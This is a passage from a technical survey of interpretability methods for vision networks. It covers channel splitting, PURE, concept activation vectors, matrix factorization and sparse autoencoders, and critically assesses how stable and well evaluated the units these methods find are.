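Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, identify mixed channels by what feeds them. If a channel detects the same thing in two classes, it should draw on the same channels in the layer below for both. They apply this idea to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

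1. Compute each channel's share of a class score by multiplying gradients by activations and adding up the products over all positions. A channel is relevant to a class if its share exceeds 3% on more than 75% of that class's training images.
2. Keep the channels that are relevant to at least two classes.
3. For each of these classes, list how much every channel in the layer below contributes to the channel's activation, averaged over the class's images.
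4. Call the channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity between two such lists is below 0.5.

Suppose the layer below has three channels. If they contribute (3, 1, 0) for one dog breed and (2, 2, 0) for another, the similarity is 0.89 and the channel probably detects something both breeds share. If their contributions are instead (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), the similarity is 0.1 and the channel counts as mixed.

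Hesse and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand. They checked their similarity measure against WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related, and nearly all class pairs with a similarity below 0.5 were also far apart there. The 3% threshold is strict, because the average share in a layer of 2,048 channels is 0.05%. The method therefore finds only channels that matter a great deal to two classes, and it misses channels that mix two concepts within one class. They do not report how many channels met the criterion, so their study gives no estimate of how common mixed channels are.

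To split a channel, they sort its incoming connections into those that mainly serve the first concept, those that mainly serve the second, and the rest. If $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the inputs from these three groups, the original channel computes $a + b + r$. Three new channels replace it:

$$c_1 = a + r, \qquad c_2 = b + r, \qquad c_3 = r, \qquad c_1 + c_2 - c_3 = a + b + r$$

The third channel corrects for counting the shared input twice. The rest of the network still receives the same value, provided that no ReLU is applied to the new channels before they are added. The predictions and accuracy should therefore stay the same, though Hesse and colleagues do not report a separate accuracy measurement. The heatmap is also unchanged, but it now divides into parts. If the original channel had a weight of 2 and $(a, b, r)$ is (3, 0, 1) at some position, the three channels contribute 8, 2 and −2,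 which add up to the original 8.

Channel 1660, for example, responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers and has a similarity of 0.47. Its generated visualization showed parts of both. After the split, each new channel's visualization mostly showed one of the two, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's.

For all the channels that met the criterion, Hesse and colleagues compared the new activations with the original ones on validation images:

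| Images shown | First new channel | Second new channel | Shared remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second concept | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The split clearly separates the two classes. However, each row should add up to exactly 100% under the formula, and the reported averages add up to 105% and 104%. This small discrepancy is a reason to compare the network's outputs before and after the split. The test also covers only the two classes used to make each split. If the original channel responds to a third thing through the shared connections, both new channels respond to it too.

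### Sorting a channel's responses by circuit

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) leaves the network unchanged and sorts the images that activate a channel. For each of the channel's 100 most activating images, the method computes how much every channel in the layer below contributed to the activation. K-means clustering then divides these lists of contributions into two groups. Each group represents a "virtual" neuron with its own circuit, meaning the set of lower channels that feed it. For a new image, the method computes the same kind of list and assigns the image to the nearest group.

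This method separated the channel's responses to lipstick from its responses to boars. In a written explanation, the channel could then be called "lipstick" on one photograph and "boar" on another, with no change to the heatmap.

Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the groups by cropping each image to the part that activates the channel and comparing the CLIP vectors of the crops. A good separation gives small distances within a group and large distances between groups. By this measure, PURE did better than clustering by the activations of the channel's own layer, and almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The result held for three sizes of ResNet and for two to five groups.

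They explain the advantage with a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The activations of the whole layer also reflect the airplanes or boats in the picture, but the contributions to this channel mostly don't.

CLIP distances are a substitute for human judgement, and Dreyer and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. K-means returns two groups even when a channel has only one meaning, so the distance between the groups is needed to judge whether the split is justified. Because the method starts from the 100 strongest responses, it can miss a second meaning that produces weaker ones.

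### Heatmaps for directions

Both methods keep the channel as the starting point. Moving to directions requires a new kind of feature map. If $v$ lists the weight of each channel in a direction, the map for that direction is the inner product of $v$ with the activations at every position:

$$D_v(x,y) = \sum_k v_k\, f_k(x,y)$$

An ordinary feature map is the case in which $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A class activation map is the case in which $v$ contains the weights of a class.

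The map shows where the activations point along $v$, but this is not always where the concept is, because the direction that a concept adds to the activations can differ from the direction that best detects it. In the superposition example of the previous section, two channels had the activations (1, 0) for snow, (0, 1) for a wheel and (1, 1) for a dog. Snow adds (1, 0), but a map for that direction is equally bright on snow and dogs. The direction (1, −1) detects snow better because it gives 1 on snow, 0 on dogs and −1 on wheels.

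To connect directions with a class, suppose a method has written the activations as a sum of directions $d_j$ with strengths $z_j$, leaving a remainder $e$. Before the ReLU, a Grad-CAM map then splits into one map per direction:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k f_k(x,y) = \sum_j (\alpha\cdot d_j)\, z_j(x,y) + \alpha\cdot e(x,y)$$

With the weights 1 and −1 for "ski resort", snow gets a weight of 1, wheels −1 and dogs 0. A dog therefore does not count as evidence for the class, although it would in a list of channels. The last term is the part of the heatmap that the directions do not explain, and a report should show it as a separate map.

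### Concept vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction learned from examples. The user collects images that contain a concept and random images that do not, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, so it can be used to detect the concept. Fong and Vedaldi's combinations of channels, described in the previous section, are learned in a similar way, but from labelled regions.

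Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, along with a score called TCAV, which is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector would raise the class score. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient of the class score at the last convolutional layer is the same for every image. TCAV can therefore only be 0 or 1 at that layer, and the size of the derivative along the vector is more informative.

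The vector also depends on the examples used to train it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) repeated the training with different random examples and found that the variance of the vectors falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Halving the standard deviation therefore requires four times as many random examples. These measurements come from language models, but the same sampling problem applies to images. Adding random examples does not remove bias in the concept images. If every picture of snow also contains skiers, the vector may detect skiers.

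### Factorizing the activations

Concept vectors can only test for things that someone thought to collect. Matrix factorization looks for directions without labels. It treats the activations at each position of each image as one row of a large matrix $A$ and approximates that matrix by a product:

$$A \approx Z D$$

Each row of $D$ is a direction, and each row of $Z$ gives the strengths of all the directions at one position. Arranging a column of $Z$ on the image's grid gives a heatmap for the corresponding direction.

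*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that several popular methods solve this problem under different constraints. K-means assigns each position to exactly one direction. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in $Z$ or $D$. This suits feature maps after a ReLU, because each position is then a sum of parts that cannot cancel. Patch tokens contain negative numbers, so Fel and colleagues use variants of NMF that relax this constraint.

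Different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce the snow, wheel and dog activations perfectly, but they represent a dog as snow plus a wheel. Adding a third direction for dogs gives an equally good reconstruction. Choosing between the two sets requires another criterion, and sparse autoencoders use the number of active directions, favoring fewer.

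### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reproduce a layer's activations from a few active units. For an activation vector $f$, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}^{T}(f - b)\big), \qquad \hat f = W_{dec}^{T} z + b$$

and training minimizes

$$\lVert f - \hat f\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity. The rows of $W_{dec}$ are the directions $d_j$, and there are usually more of them than channels in the layer. In the dog example, describing a dog as snow plus a wheel adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A separate dog unit whose direction has length 1 needs a strength of only $\sqrt 2$, about 1.41, so training favours it. Instead of penalizing activity, many recent SAEs keep only the $K$ strongest units and set the others to zero.

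SAEs suit large datasets because they train in batches. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on all of ImageNet, using 196 positions per image for DINOv2. The SAEs reconstructed activations better than the factorization methods did with the same number of active units. Among 16,000 units from DINOv2, one was active on barbers but not on their clients, and another was active on the shadows of dogs. These examples were selected, but a fixed list of labels would probably lack both concepts.

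Barez and colleagues describe several common faults in SAEs, drawing mainly on language models. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the units may never activate. A general unit can also stay silent because a more specific unit already includes part of its direction. For example, the heatmap for a "dog" unit would be dark on a terrier if a "terrier" unit were active there, even though the network had recognised a dog.

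### Different runs, different units

Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same DINOv2 activations, changing only the random seed. They paired the directions from two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. The table also gives the share of activation variance that each method reconstructs.

| Method | Variance reconstructed | Similarity between runs |
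|---|---|---|
| SAE with activity penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| SAE keeping the $K$ strongest units | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

They take a value around 0.5 to mean that about half the concepts reappear in a second run and half are new. The average could be the same if every direction reappeared in a substantially altered form. In either case, a unit from one run may have no close match in the next. Replacing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect, so the units also depend on the images used to find them.

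The archetypal SAE in the last row addresses this by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. In practice, the averages are taken over 32,000 cluster centres instead of individual activations, and the relaxed version lets directions deviate slightly from these averages.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute that this constraint causes the stability. The archetypal runs all started from the same directions, the cluster centres, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random ones. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on DINOv2 and measured distance as 1 minus the average similarity, so lower values mean more stable directions. The distance was 0.433 for an ordinary SAE with random starts, 0.243 for the archetypal SAE, and 0.068 for an ordinary SAE that started from the cluster centres.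 In this test, a shared starting point made the runs agree more than the constraint did.

They also trained both kinds of SAE on a language model from different starting points. After 50 million tokens, the distance to the nearest direction in the other run was about 0.17 for the ordinary SAE and 0.35 for the archetypal one, so the constraint slowed convergence between runs.

Neither experiment tried other settings, and the vision experiment used only images of rabbits, but it still shows that agreement between runs is evidence for a unit only if the runs start from different directions. The activations should also be centred first, because directions that stand for different things look similar if all the activations share a large average component. The cluster centres in DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.298 before centring and about zero afterwards.

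### Testing a learned direction

Even a direction that is found in every run may not affect the prediction. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a unit removes the behaviour associated with its concept, whether activating it alone produces that behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. These tests correspond to the ablation and selectivity tests for channels.

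Removing a direction takes more care than setting a channel to zero. One option is to subtract the activation's whole component along the direction. In the superposition example, removing the snow direction (1, 0) this way changes a dog's activation from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which is the same input the next layer receives for a wheel. The other option is to subtract only $z_j d_j$, the part that the decomposition attributes to snow. This leaves the dog intact if the decomposition has a separate dog unit. The result of an ablation therefore depends on the other units as well as the one removed.

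Fel and colleagues assess whether a ResNet-50 uses the directions an SAE finds by comparing them with the class weights. For each class, they find the direction most closely aligned with the class's weight vector, then average the cosine similarities across classes. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.23 to 0.33, depending on their size, and archetypal SAEs scored about 0.6. They interpret high alignment as a sign that the SAE has recovered directions the classifier uses. But if a class depends equally on four perpendicular concepts, each concept's direction has a similarity of 0.5 with the class weights. A direction that scored 1 would represent the whole class, so it would not help to explain it.

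Another of their tests measures whether single units detect the objects in collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. On the ResNet, the best units reached an average accuracy of 81.5% for an ordinary SAE and 96.3% for an archetypal one. The 81.5% is less impressive than it looks, because each object is absent from most of the collages. A unit that never activates is right 80% of the time with 20 possible objects and 56% of the time with 9.

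Automated scores for names also need a control. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds a captioning step so that vision SAEs can be evaluated automatically. In language models, however, such scores can be high even when the network has random weights, as the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) indicates. The direct counterpart of the weight randomization test for heatmaps is to train a second SAE on a network with random weights and report its scores beside those of the first.

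### Comparisons with plain channels

For known concepts, Fong and Vedaldi's experiments already favour directions over single channels. The evidence for directions found without labels is more mixed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares SAE units with the original units of CLIP's vision transformer. It scores each unit's monosemanticity by averaging the DINOv2 similarity between pairs of images, weighting each pair by how strongly both images activate the unit. A score near 1 means the unit responds to very similar images. The best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best SAE unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86 even when the SAE had no more units than the layer. In one SAE of this size, about 90% of the units scored higher than the original units.

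The score matches people's judgement fairly well. In 1,000 questions, crowd workers saw the 16 most activating images for each of two units and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. They agreed with the score on 79.0% of questions, and on 93.5% of those where the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

But the score also rewards units for being inactive on most images. Suppose ten of 1,000 images show koalas, and similarity is 0.9 between any two koala images and 0 between all other pairs. A unit with an activation of 1 on the koalas and 0 elsewhere scores 0.9. If its activation elsewhere is 0.5 instead, it scores about 0.0003, although the same ten images still activate it most strongly. Original units rarely have an activation of exactly zero, and the score rescales each unit's lowest activation to 0 and its highest to 1, so their typical values lie in between. Part of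 the gap therefore reflects sparsity, which SAEs have by design. The study reports crowd workers' agreement with the score but not how often they preferred SAE units to original ones, which could have tested for this.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) recommends checking such scores against large experiments with people. Zimmermann and colleagues' prediction task would suit this comparison because people must predict a unit's activations for new images.

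More focused units also reproduce less of the original activations. In the CLIP study, an SAE with the usual limit of up to 20 active units reproduced 66.8% of the variance, so any explanation based on those units misses a third of it. The SAE reproduced 31.3% with one active unit and 74.9% with 50.

In the same study, the researchers ran a causal test on LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. Raising the activation of a "pencil" unit turned a love poem into a text about pencils. The researchers then raised 1,000 units one at a time, with a white image as input, and asked for a one-word description. The similarity between the answer and the unit's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, correct pairs of images and class names averaged 0.283 and random pairs 0.185. This is good evidence that many of the units can control the model's output. However, the test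 compared steered output only with unsteered output, so it doesn't show how well steering the original units would have worked.

These results are also weak evidence about the channels of a ResNet. The original units in the CLIP study are entries of the class token or of the model's final output, and the previous section gave reasons not to expect such entries to align with concepts. Channels after a ReLU are a stronger baseline. The pilot in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* also favoured SAE directions, but it did not test whether the network relies on the units.
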